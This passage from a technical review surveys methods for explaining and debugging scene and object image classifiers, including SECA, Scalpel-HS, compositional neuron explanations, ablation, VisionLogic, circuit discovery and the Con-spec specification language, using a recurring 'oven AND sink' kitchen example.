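Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE, an automatic method that cuts photographs into segments, groups similar ones and estimates how much each group matters to the network. ACE returns unnamed sets of ten image patches, so they had to name the sets themselves, and they kept a set only if at least five patches showed a recognisable concept. For the retrained fish network, this left "white or light grey" and "white or beige". SECA's list is far more useful to someone who wants to fix the training data. But in these experiments the people who planted the shortcuts also annotated SECA's heatmaps, so they knew what to look for. ACE is also an older method, and *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) describes later automatic methods, including ICE and CRAFT, that address some of its weaknesses.

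### How many photographs, and whose words

Balayn and colleagues recommend about 300 annotated photographs. They ran SECA on 400, then checked how many of the resulting concepts it recovered from smaller samples of other photographs. With 300 photographs, it recovered nearly all concepts with a V above 0.2, and with 200, at least 90% of them. For concepts with a V above 0.4, 100 photographs were enough. This test measures whether SECA's answers are stable, but stable answers can still be wrong if the heatmap method makes the same mistake on every photograph. The test also covered only tasks with two or three classes.

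They treat concepts with a V below 0.2 as possible noise, and this cutoff matters more than the 5% threshold. The pedestrian table had 78 concepts, which can form 3,003 pairs. If none were linked to the prediction, about 150 pairs would pass at 5%. With 300 photographs and two classes, a V of 0.2 or higher would occur by chance about 0.05% of the time, so only one or two pairs would pass.

The researchers posted the fish heatmaps on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to see whether paid workers could do the annotation. Three workers annotated each batch of ten photographs, taking 28 minutes on average. The table compares the significant concepts from the workers' annotations with those from the researchers' own. Precision is the share of the workers' concepts that the researchers also had, and recall is the share of the researchers' concepts that the workers found.

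| Detail of the researchers' labels | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the gap to vocabulary. Where they had written "shellfish" and "sauce", workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". Workers also distinguished caudal from dorsal fins, which the researchers had not. The merging program also made mistakes, such as grouping a lobster's antenna with words about computer networks. Their explanation is plausible, and the workers did find the main background shortcuts. But Balayn and colleagues give no corrected score, so their conclusion that crowds are about as accurate as trained annotators depends on their reading of the examples.

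Workers using different words for the same object is a particular problem for combinations of concepts. If half the workers write "oven" and half write "stove", and the program fails to merge the two, the support for "oven AND sink" falls by about half. SECA treats disagreement between workers as extra coverage, on the reasoning that the significance test will remove random mistakes, but the test won't remove mistakes that workers share. If workers can tell that a photograph shows a kitchen, and so read an ambiguous bright patch as an oven, the mistake is correlated with the class and will look like a finding.

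### Scalpel-HS and confident errors

SECA describes what a network seems to use but doesn't ask people what it should use. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) added that question in *What Should You Know?*, which presents a system called Scalpel-HS. They wanted to find confident errors, called "unknown unknowns". Their opening example is a kitchen that a network labels "conference room". The heatmap highlights a chair and the ceiling, while people point to the microwave, oven, counter and sink. They also use the oven-and-sink example, but replace the oven with a mirror to suggest a bathroom.

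Scalpel-HS begins with a program that lists the objects in each photograph and the relations between them, such as "chair at table". Another program groups similar photographs and picks a representative from each group, so workers need to see only a few hundred.

One set of workers does the SHOULD-KNOW task. They correct the list of objects and relations, rate each from 1 to 20 for its relevance to recognising the room, and add anything missing. Then they choose the smallest set that is enough to identify the scene. For a kitchen that set might be "oven, sink", so people with no special expertise produce something close to a conjunctive rule. According to the companion page for *What Should You Know?*, the workers also check that the scene's label is right.

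Other workers do the REALLY-KNOWS task, which resembles SECA. They box and name what the heatmap highlights and rate its relevance. Scalpel-HS compares the two sets of answers and describes each error by the true room, the concept at fault and the predicted room. "Kitchen, minus oven, conference room" means the network missed the oven. "Conference room, plus sofa, living room" means the network chose the wrong room because of a sofa. The system then flags other confidently labelled photographs in the same group, since they are likely to be errors of the same kind.

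The "minus" descriptions need careful interpretation. A heatmap for "conference room" rates what mattered to the conference-room output. The oven may have raised the kitchen score, as it should, but not enough to outweigh the effect of a table and twelve chairs. In that case, the oven might not stand out on the heatmap. The comparison also splits up the workers' smallest sufficient set, because it looks for missing concepts and doesn't test whether the network combines them.

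### How well Scalpel-HS finds errors

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet and DenseNet, on 60,000 photographs of nine kinds of room. They introduced nine biases by leaving photographs out of the training data. For one bias, they removed photographs of kitchens with ovens, so the training data contained no examples linking ovens to kitchens. For another, they removed photographs with beds from every class except bedrooms. They tested the networks on photographs from two collections, Places and MIT67, and had workers annotate 300 from each.

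They compared Scalpel-HS with five other methods: random selection, two methods that look for unusual photographs, one that looks for uncertain predictions, and UUB, which was designed to find confident errors. UUB was generally the best of these five. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Network and test photographs | Misleading concept: UUB | Misleading concept: Scalpel-HS | Missed concept: UUB | Missed concept: Scalpel-HS |
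|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Places | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| ResNet, MIT67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet, Places | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet, MIT67 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report an average gain of 31% over UUB. They also claim the best result on every measure, but for ResNet's missed-concept errors, UUB had higher recall on Places (0.63 against 0.53), and one of the methods for unusual photographs had slightly higher precision on MIT67. On Places, the gain for missed concepts is small for both networks.

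For the kitchens without ovens, Scalpel-HS found 38% of ResNet's errors on Places and 47% on MIT67, and a little over half of its flags on Places were correct. It did worst on some biases that involved a relation, such as "woman at table" in conference rooms, where its F1 score was 0.13 on Places and 0.08 on MIT67. These scores are discouraging for anyone who wants to test how concepts relate, though one such bias had only 16 errors to find. The system also found errors that nobody had planted, such as kitchens labelled "bathroom" where the network had apparently missed the oven and the counter.

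Asking people what the model should know helped only modestly. Adding the SHOULD-KNOW task to the REALLY-KNOWS task improved precision and recall by 5% each, with a larger benefit to precision when few photographs were annotated. These figures measure how much human requirements help in finding errors. The requirements may help more in explaining errors, which is harder to score.

The annotation was cheap, at £480 for both tasks. Each task had 300 workers, who were paid £0.80 each, or about £7.41 an hour. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues checked a random sample of the answers and found it satisfactory, but this check doesn't measure how often two workers would choose the same smallest set for the same kitchen.

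Some disagreement comes from how the task is designed. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) later asked workers, in *Perspective*, to judge whether a photograph was atypical for its class. Workers were faster and more accurate when they could also see similar photographs and typical members of the class. A worker who sees only one kitchen at a time has little basis for deciding which objects distinguish kitchens from other rooms.

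### Developers looking for bugs

These methods are only useful if developers can act on the results. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour each with a faulty bird classifier. The classifier had much the same planted biases as the network in Ziengs's second experiment, including cacti in the training photographs of gila woodpeckers. Participants could look at heatmaps, SECA's rules, a table of which birds the network confused, and a page of expert knowledge about each species.

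Participants found 3.5 bugs on average, and experienced ones found up to seven. A bug counted fully only if the participant also proposed a sensible fix. Several participants with little computer vision experience didn't know where to start and found one bug or none. Three experienced participants found fewer than two because they had no interest in examining which features the network used, and the researchers left these three out of the charts.

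Participants mostly looked for causes of wrong labels. They did not think of cases where the network was right for the wrong reason, such as a woodpecker identified from a cactus, unless the researchers prompted them. The oven-and-sink test is meant to catch such cases. Less experienced participants also dismissed rare errors, though errors that are rare in the test photographs may be common elsewhere. Balayn and colleagues add that explanations sometimes overwhelmed people or led them to the wrong bug through confirmation bias.

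The wording on the screen may have misled participants. It gave the percentage of times that "the features led to a correct prediction", but SECA had only counted how often a highlighted concept and a correct prediction occurred together. Participants could also use a search page to ask "what if there were no cactus?", but it showed them other photographs without a cactus, which may differ in many other ways, such as the light or the bird's pose.

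Every participant had the explanations, so the study doesn't show how many bugs they would have found from the table of errors alone. The explanations may have added little. In the earlier *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, people failed to identify defective models from heatmap-style explanations and relied mainly on the models' predictions. The two results are compatible, since SECA's named concepts and search tools offer more than heatmaps do, but measuring how much they add would require a comparison group without them.

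### Replacing the workers with another model

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues argued that automatic labelling was too crude for this work. The program they tried outlined an ambulance as a single object and labelled it a bus, without labelling the stripes or the flashing light. More recent methods replace workers with vision-language models, which learn from many images paired with text and can score how well a phrase fits a picture.

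*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) attaches a second branch to an image classifier and trains it to imitate a vision-language model's internal numbers. The branch names concepts in the image, and the method estimates where each concept is and how much it contributes to the prediction. *Show and Tell* (2025) also produces concept maps without human labels. In *Rounded or Streamlined* (2026), a language model proposes the parts of an object and their attributes, a program removes near-duplicates, and a vision-language model scores how well the remaining concepts fit a set of images. This method also automates part of the SHOULD-KNOW task, although people can still supply example concepts.

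Automatic labels avoid some of the vocabulary problem and cost much less per image. But a model that labels the whole photograph may name things that did not affect the prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) gives the example of a cat photograph for which an earlier method's explanation was "cushions". The paper's own method first isolates the features that mattered to the classifier, and produces "whisker spots". The paper also criticizes explanations learned from human annotations for reflecting the annotators' biases.

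The labelling model and the classifier may also share errors. If both learned from photographs in which ovens and kitchens go together, the labelling model may report an oven in a kitchen even when the oven is hidden, which would make the rule "oven, therefore kitchen" look stronger than it is. People make this mistake too, but several independent workers can at least disagree.

There does not appear to be a published figure for how closely these labels agree with people's when machines and crowd workers name the same highlighted regions. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (2023) contains SECA's image sets with concept annotations at several levels of detail. A tester could use these to compare a vision-language model's labels with those of several people for the same regions.

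The tester would need to correct for chance. If two annotators each mark "oven" in a random 10% of photographs, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave the oven out. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement on 91% of the photographs would then give a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The tester should also compute kappa between people, because a machine is unlikely to agree with people more than they agree with each other. For a rule like oven AND sink, it makes sense to compute kappa for the two objects together as well as for each one, since an annotator who misses either object will record the wrong entry for the photograph.

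## Describing a scene classifier's neurons as logical formulas

Heatmaps connect a photograph's pixels to a network's output but don't show the steps in between. If the network has anything like an oven detector, it must be in those steps. Several research groups have therefore used annotated concepts to describe what single *neurons* in scene classifiers respond to. Some of these descriptions are formulas with AND, OR and NOT. They look like the kitchen rule, but AND has a different meaning in them.

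Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Researchers usually count each filter as one neuron. At each position, the neuron produces a number called its activation, which is high where the filter's pattern appears. The last convolutional layer of the scene classifiers discussed here has 512 neurons, so each photograph yields 512 coarse maps of activations. The developers labelled only scenes, so the network learned what each neuron detects without labels for those patterns.

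### Comparing a neuron with a concept

To describe a neuron, researchers run the network on a *probe set*, a collection of images in which people or a program have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. They enlarge the neuron's map to the size of the image and keep only the positions with the highest activations. Bau, Zhu and colleagues, for example, keep the top 1% of positions across all images in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They then compare this active region with the region of each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

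IoU = positions in both regions / positions in at least one of them.

The score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). Here is an invented strip of eight positions from a kitchen photograph.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Oven | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Sink | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | – |

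The neuron and the oven share three of the five positions that either one covers, so the IoU for "oven" is 3/5 = 0.60. For "sink" it is 1/5 = 0.20. With only these two concepts available, the neuron gets the label "oven".

Real scores are much lower. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as matching a concept if the IoU is at least 0.04. By that standard, the last convolutional layer of their network, a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene, had neurons for 51 objects, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One neuron matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet its peak activation alone separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

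The low scores are partly due to how IoU is calculated. If a neuron is active at 1% of all positions and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 1/5 = 0.20, even if every active position lies on the concept. The score therefore favours concepts that cover about as much area as the active region. A neuron that reliably marks oven handles would have a low IoU with "oven" because a handle covers only a small part of an oven.

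### From single concepts to formulas

A single label can also be too narrow to describe a neuron. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed descriptions that combine several concepts. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using 1,105 concepts that covered scenes, objects, parts and colours. They counted a neuron as active at the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest.

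There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so the program uses beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to other concepts with AND, OR or AND NOT, scores the resulting formulas and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a gain of 68%. Some gain was inevitable, because a higher limit still allows the shorter formulas. But longer formulas can also correct a misleading label. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula covers pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

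Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 of them (69%) responded to some meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of these, the words in the formula seem unrelated, but the things they name look alike. "Cradle OR bus OR fire escape", for instance, describes vertical rails, which the annotations don't label. Another ten had a formula that narrowed a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The remaining 40 neurons were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

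Their appendix includes a neuron whose best single concept is "kitchen" (0.046). Its three-concept formula is "youth hostel OR stove OR galley" (0.058), and the ten-concept version adds "microwave" and "work surface", among others (0.070). This neuron seems to respond to many kinds of kitchen equipment, and its formula doesn't require any two to appear together.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and they extend the method to lower ranges. The method also needs pixel-level annotations and, according to *CoSy* (2024), mainly suits convolutional neurons.

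Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards candidates early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds it. With overlapping annotations, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of the neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. The loss in fit was small. For the ResNet neurons where the formulas differed, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search.

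A formula found by beam search can score close to the best formula but differ in meaning. For one neuron, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white" (0.036), while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink" (0.040). Only the first requires sinks to be white. La Rosa and Gilpin report that the disagreements often involve AND and AND NOT, so anyone studying combinations of concepts has reason to be especially careful with beam-search results.

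### Two labels on one pixel

In these formulas, AND keeps only the positions that carry both labels, as La Rosa and Gilpin explain. An oven and a sink occupy different parts of a photograph, so "oven AND sink" covers no positions, and the formula's IoU is 0 for every neuron.

Suppose the neuron in the strip above follows the kitchen rule strictly, and becomes active on ovens and sinks only when the photograph contains both. In a second kitchen photograph, an oven fills four positions, there is no sink, and the neuron stays silent. The scores over the two photographs are:

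| Formula | Positions shared with the neuron | Positions in at least one region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| sink | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| oven OR sink | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| oven AND sink | 0 | 4 | 0.00 |

The search would return the formula "oven OR sink" for this neuron, although the neuron fires only when a photograph contains both objects. A reader who took the formula for a rule about photographs would wrongly conclude that either object alone is enough.

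The ANDs that Mu and Andreas found join labels that can apply to the same position in an image, as in "dining room AND table" or "street AND sky AND white". A scene label covers the whole photograph, so "bed AND bedroom" picks out the beds in photographs of bedrooms. This formula relates an object to its surroundings, but it represents the surroundings with the scene label, which the classifier is trained to predict, rather than with a second object.

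For the kitchen, a tester could similarly add a label, "photograph contains a sink", that covers every position in any photograph with a sink. The existing annotations already show which photographs these are. In the example, "oven AND photograph contains a sink" has an IoU of 3/5 = 0.60, compared with 0.33 for "oven" alone. Mu and Andreas did not include labels like this, and they left spatial relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work.

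The new label would help only if the probe set contained enough ovens without sinks. La Rosa and Gilpin found a case where beam search described a neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This formula suggests that the neuron does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but nobody could have observed this because the dataset has no images of them.

### How the probe set changes the labels

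The choice of images affects ordinary labels too. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) labelled neurons in one ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, using the probe sets ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons labelled with both sets, 60 received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

Such a neuron might respond to both, and then both labels would be right but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this and found that the label from one set usually scored below 0.04 on the other. They saw the same instability when they represented a concept by a pattern across many neurons. For 32 concepts, the patterns learned from the two sets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical, although each pattern recognised its concept reasonably well.

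Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts in the image. For "corn field", the model fitted on Pascal images gave weight to dogs, and the one fitted on ADE20k images did not. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The classifier was the same, so the difference must come from the images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the classifier's training data. That is sound advice for a kitchen classifier, but it conflicts with the need for unusual pictures, such as an oven without a sink. A tester may need one set to name the neurons and another to work out how the network combines them.

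Another objection is that explaining "kitchen" by "stove" assumes the network finds stoves first and then infers the kitchen. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how easy each concept is to learn by training simple classifiers on the internal numbers of a standard network. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which adjusts for how common each concept is. The class "kitchen" scored 33.9%. The five concepts that an existing method rated most important for it all scored lower: work surface 24.8%, stove 18.2%, cabinet 10.3%, refrigerator 8.8% and doorframe 2.8%. The median was 7.6% across all concepts in the collection, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes.

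They conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This goes a little too far, because several weak cues can be reliable in combination. If five independent cues each point to the right room 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise kitchens well from unreliable traces of stoves and cabinets, but it would then be wrong to say that the network "detects the stove". Unreliable detectors would most affect a strict rule such as oven AND sink, since it fails whenever either detector fails.

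Third, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to mark which of the listed concepts appeared in a photograph. The workers found 72% of those present when the list had 8 concepts, and 57% when it had 32. Most preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. With 8-concept explanations, they predicted the classifier's output correctly about 65% of the time, hardly better than the 60% they managed with example images alone. A two-concept rule is well within these limits, but a full set of ten-concept formulas for 512 neurons, with up to 5,120 terms, exceeds them.

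### Pasting objects in and switching neurons off

Overlap shows only that a neuron's activity correlates with a concept. Mu and Andreas also used their formulas to predict how changing a photograph would alter the label. In their network, the last convolutional layer feeds almost directly into the class scores, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how much the neuron's activity adds to that class's score.

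The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole". Colouring the water in a swimming hole blue changed the label to "grotto", and several other networks misclassified the image in the same way. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label to "clean room", though only in the network whose neurons had been studied. This worked fairly reliably if the igloo was large enough. Pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable.

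These are real predictions, since the formulas suggested the changes in advance. But Mu and Andreas built the images by hand for a few classes, so the results don't show how often such predictions succeed. Pasting in an igloo also affects many neurons at once. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

A more direct test is *ablation*, which means switching off part of the network and measuring what changes. Bau and colleagues forced chosen neurons to output zero, without changing or retraining the rest of the network. For each scene, they measured how accurately the network could distinguish it from all other scenes, where chance is 50%. They ranked the neurons by their individual effect on accuracy for the training images, then switched off groups of them and tested the network on new images.

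| Neurons switched off | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important neurons for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off 20 neurons out of 512 almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and barely affected the other scenes. On average over the 365 scenes, removing a scene's 20 most important neurons reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

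These results also help with an older dispute. An earlier ablation study suggested that neurons that respond selectively to one class may be useless or even harmful to the network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), however, reported that selectivity does predict a neuron's importance if one measures accuracy on specific classes. The ski resort figures show why the choice of measure matters, because the drop in overall accuracy, from 53.3% to 52.6%, would look negligible on its own.

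Ablation is good evidence that the network uses these neurons, but weaker evidence that it uses the concept *snow*, because a neuron that matches snow imperfectly also responds to other things, and ablation removes those responses too. Setting a neuron to zero may also put the later layers in a state that no real photograph produces.

Nor do accuracy figures show how the network combines its neurons. Take the earlier network that gives an oven 3 points and a sink 1 point, and answers "kitchen" above 3.5. Switching off either detector changes the label of every kitchen, exactly as in a network with a strict AND. The scores tell the two apart:

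| Detectors left on | Adding points | Strict AND |
|---|---|---|
| oven and sink | 4 | 4 |
| oven only | 3 | 0 |
| sink only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 |

A tester who had found an oven neuron and a sink neuron could run all four conditions and report the scores.

### VisionLogic: a few neurons per prediction

Geng, Jiang and colleagues combine thresholds on neurons with changes to the image in *VisionLogic* (2025). Their method works on the last step of a classifier, where

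class score = constant for the class + sum of (weight × activation) over all neurons.

For one photograph, the program sorts the neurons by how much each adds to the score of the predicted class. It starts from the constants and adds the neurons one at a time until the predicted class has the highest score. The neurons added so far form the explanation.

The program next turns each of these neurons into a *predicate*, a statement that is true or false of an image. The predicate is true of a new photograph if the neuron's activation reaches a threshold. For each class, the threshold is the neuron's lowest activation among the training photographs it helped to explain, or its highest if the activations are negative. On new photographs, 97.4% to 98.9% of the selected neurons that had a predicate for the class also met its threshold.

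Finally, the program looks for the part of the photograph that makes the predicate true. It blurs the region that a heatmap for that neuron marks most strongly. If the predicate stays true, it blurs larger regions until the predicate becomes false. People then look at the regions found this way in many photographs and name what they have in common, such as "fox ears". This method doesn't need an annotated probe set, but the names depend on who chooses them. One predicate picked out both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular.

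The explanations are short. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the median number of selected neurons was one for a ResNet-50, three for the transformer ViT-B/16, four for ConvNeXt-Base and seven for Swin-T. But the network may also use neurons that are not listed. Suppose an oven neuron adds 3 points to "kitchen" and none to "bathroom", and a sink neuron adds 1 point to each. The oven neuron alone puts "kitchen" ahead, so the program stops without listing the sink neuron.

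A longer list can mislead in the other direction. If "bathroom" starts with a constant of 3.5 and the sink neuron adds its point only to "kitchen", the program lists both neurons, and the result looks like oven AND sink. But the scores are still only added together, because the last step of these classifiers is a sum. If a network responds to an oven and a sink together more than to the two separately, the combination must happen in an earlier layer, and a single neuron at the end may already represent it. Geng and colleagues accordingly present their lists as explanations of predictions the network has already made, not as rules that assign classes.

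The blurring test clearly improves on overlap alone because it changes the image and checks how the neuron responds. It has two weaknesses for the kitchen rule. When a heatmap marks several separate regions, the program blurs them all at once, so an accepted region that contains an oven and a sink does not show whether the neuron needed both. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron may also react to the blur itself.

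Geng and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. After exclusions, 465 participants studied photographs with a network's predictions, and most also saw explanations. They then guessed the network's predictions for new photographs. Compared with people who saw no explanations, those who used VisionLogic were 25% more accurate on huskies and wolves, 10% more accurate on otters and beavers, and 2% less accurate on two kinds of fox. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues list significant differences between VisionLogic and two rival methods, ACE and CRAFT, but not between VisionLogic and no explanation.

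### Circuits in vision models

Studying single neurons doesn't show how information travels between layers. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is enough to carry out one task, such as recognising one class. To find one, researchers collect example images of the class, score the network's components on them and discard the components that seem unnecessary.

The circuit that a search finds depends on the examples used, much as neuron labels depend on the probe set. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change the circuit unpredictably. They therefore run the search many times, each time on a random subset of the examples. They include a component if almost every run includes it, exclude it if almost every run excludes it, and otherwise leave it undecided.

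They prove that the decisions it does make would survive up to r changes to the examples, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

Here p is the chance of leaving out each image in a run, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Because the program estimates the shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds at a confidence level that the user chooses.

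On images unlike those used to find the circuits, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones, with up to 41% fewer neurons. In the circuit for "African crocodile", the method dropped a bird neuron and kept one for teeth. However, a stable circuit can still rely on shortcuts. If every example kitchen has white cabinets, every random subset of the examples will too, and a neuron for white cabinets will look stable.

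In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) trace the connections between a vision transformer's components instead of listing the components. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and exchanges information between them. For each photograph, a program makes a second version by removing the main object and filling the gap with plausible background. The researchers run the network on both versions. They then replace the signal on one connection with the signal from the version without the object, and drop the connection from the circuit if the class score hardly changes.

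They call a circuit faithful if performance stays within a small margin ε when only its connections carry the original signal:

performance of the whole network − performance of the circuit ≤ ε.

They report circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods. They also used the circuits to correct some errors, including some caused by text added to an image, which suggests that the circuits capture something the network uses.

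This method would need some adaptation for kitchens, which have no single main object to remove. A tester would have to remove ovens and sinks separately. The resulting circuit would show which connections matter for each object and where the two routes meet. It would not show how the network combines them there, because a network that adds points for each object and one that applies AND could both need the same connections.

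### Four conditions for a proposed mechanism

Researchers have judged claims about a network's mechanisms by varying criteria. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared standard. It treats the network as a series of steps and the proposed mechanism as a readable program with the same number of steps. A program for recognizing kitchens could have two steps. The first records whether the photograph contains an oven and whether it contains a sink, and the second answers "kitchen" if both are present.

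The tester needs two translations between the programs. *Abstraction* converts the network's internal numbers into the readable program's terms, here a yes or no for each object. *Concretization* converts those answers back into numbers that the rest of the network can process. The mechanism must then meet four conditions, each for at least a share 1 − ε of the images:

1. *Prefix equivalence.* After every step, the translated state of the network matches what the readable program has computed from the same photograph. The network's internal answers about the oven and the sink must therefore be right.
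2. *Component equivalence.* Each readable step, applied to the network's own translated state, gives the network's next state. Applying AND to the network's answers must give the network's label.
3. *Prefix replaceability.* If the readable program does all the steps up to some point and the network finishes the work, the final label stays the same.
4. *Component replaceability.* The final label also stays the same if the readable program takes over only one step.

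The conditions on prefixes exist because small errors accumulate. Ten steps that are each wrong on 2% of images could together be wrong on up to 20%.

Checking the conditions takes little work once the translations exist. The tester counts the images that violate each condition and calculates a confidence interval for the error rate. If none of 200 images violates a condition, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 1.8%.

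None of the methods above fully meets this standard. Intersection over union resembles a loose check of the first condition for one neuron at a time. Bau and colleagues tested whether the network uses certain neurons by replacing them with zeros. They did not replace them with the output of a readable rule, which would have tested an account of what the neurons do. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated their conditions on two small transformers, one for modular addition and one that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They did not test an image classifier, where good translations would be much harder to build. They describe the conditions as necessary but say they may not be sufficient.

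The kitchen example shows two ways a wrong mechanism could pass. First, the conditions are defined for a particular set of images. On the earlier test set of kitchens and bathrooms, a network that meets all four conditions for "oven AND sink" also meets them for "oven" alone. Second, the conditions compare final labels rather than scores, so the network that adds points would pass as an AND if nothing else affected its labels.

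Concretization offers a way to test the network without the missing photographs. A tester could enter "oven, no sink" directly as internal numbers, run the rest of the network, and see whether it still outputs "kitchen". The result would be only as reliable as the translation, since the network may behave strangely on numbers that no photograph would produce.

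## Writing the expected rule as a specification and checking it

Ziengs first collected requirements from experts, but a person still had to judge whether each heatmap met them. A *specification* is a requirement written precisely enough for a program to check. A proof shows that a specification has no exceptions within a stated range of inputs, while a test runs the classifier on examples and counts the exceptions. A proof attempt or a test can reveal that a classifier breaks the kitchen rule. An explanation starts from a label the classifier has already given and selects the rule that fits best, but this method always returns some rule from the expert's list.

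### A language for comparing concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) designed a specification language called Con-spec in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. It has two basic statements about an image:

- *wheels > ears* means that the concept "wheels" is stronger in the image than "ears".
- *predict(truck)* means that the classifier labels the image "truck".

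NOT, AND and OR combine these into longer formulas, including "if" statements (written ⟹). For example, "predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears" requires every image the classifier labels "truck" to show wheels more strongly than ears. A classifier satisfies a formula over a set of inputs if the formula is true for every input in the set.

Con-spec has no basic statement for "the image contains an oven". Mangal and colleagues define hasCon(oven) to be true if "oven" is stronger than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this definition breaks the kitchen rule. hasCon(oven) would require oven > sink, and hasCon(sink) would require sink > oven, so no image could have both. Any classifier would then satisfy "if oven and sink, then kitchen", because the condition would never apply. To avoid this, they usually compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image. With "bathtub"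 and "bed" as the irrelevant concepts,

hasCon(oven) = (oven > bathtub) AND (oven > bed),

and likewise for the sink. The kitchen rule then becomes two formulas:

(hasCon(oven) AND hasCon(sink)) ⟹ predict(kitchen)

predict(kitchen) ⟹ (hasCon(oven) AND hasCon(sink))

The first formula makes the two objects sufficient for the label, and the second makes them necessary. A classifier that relies on the oven alone satisfies the first formula but violates the second when it applies the label "kitchen" to a room with an oven and no sink.

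A Con-spec formula describes one image at a time, so it cannot state that removing the sink from a photograph would lower the kitchen score. It also refers to labels, not scores, so, like the four conditions of Palumbo and colleagues, it can fail to distinguish adding points from a strict AND.

### Reading concepts through CLIP

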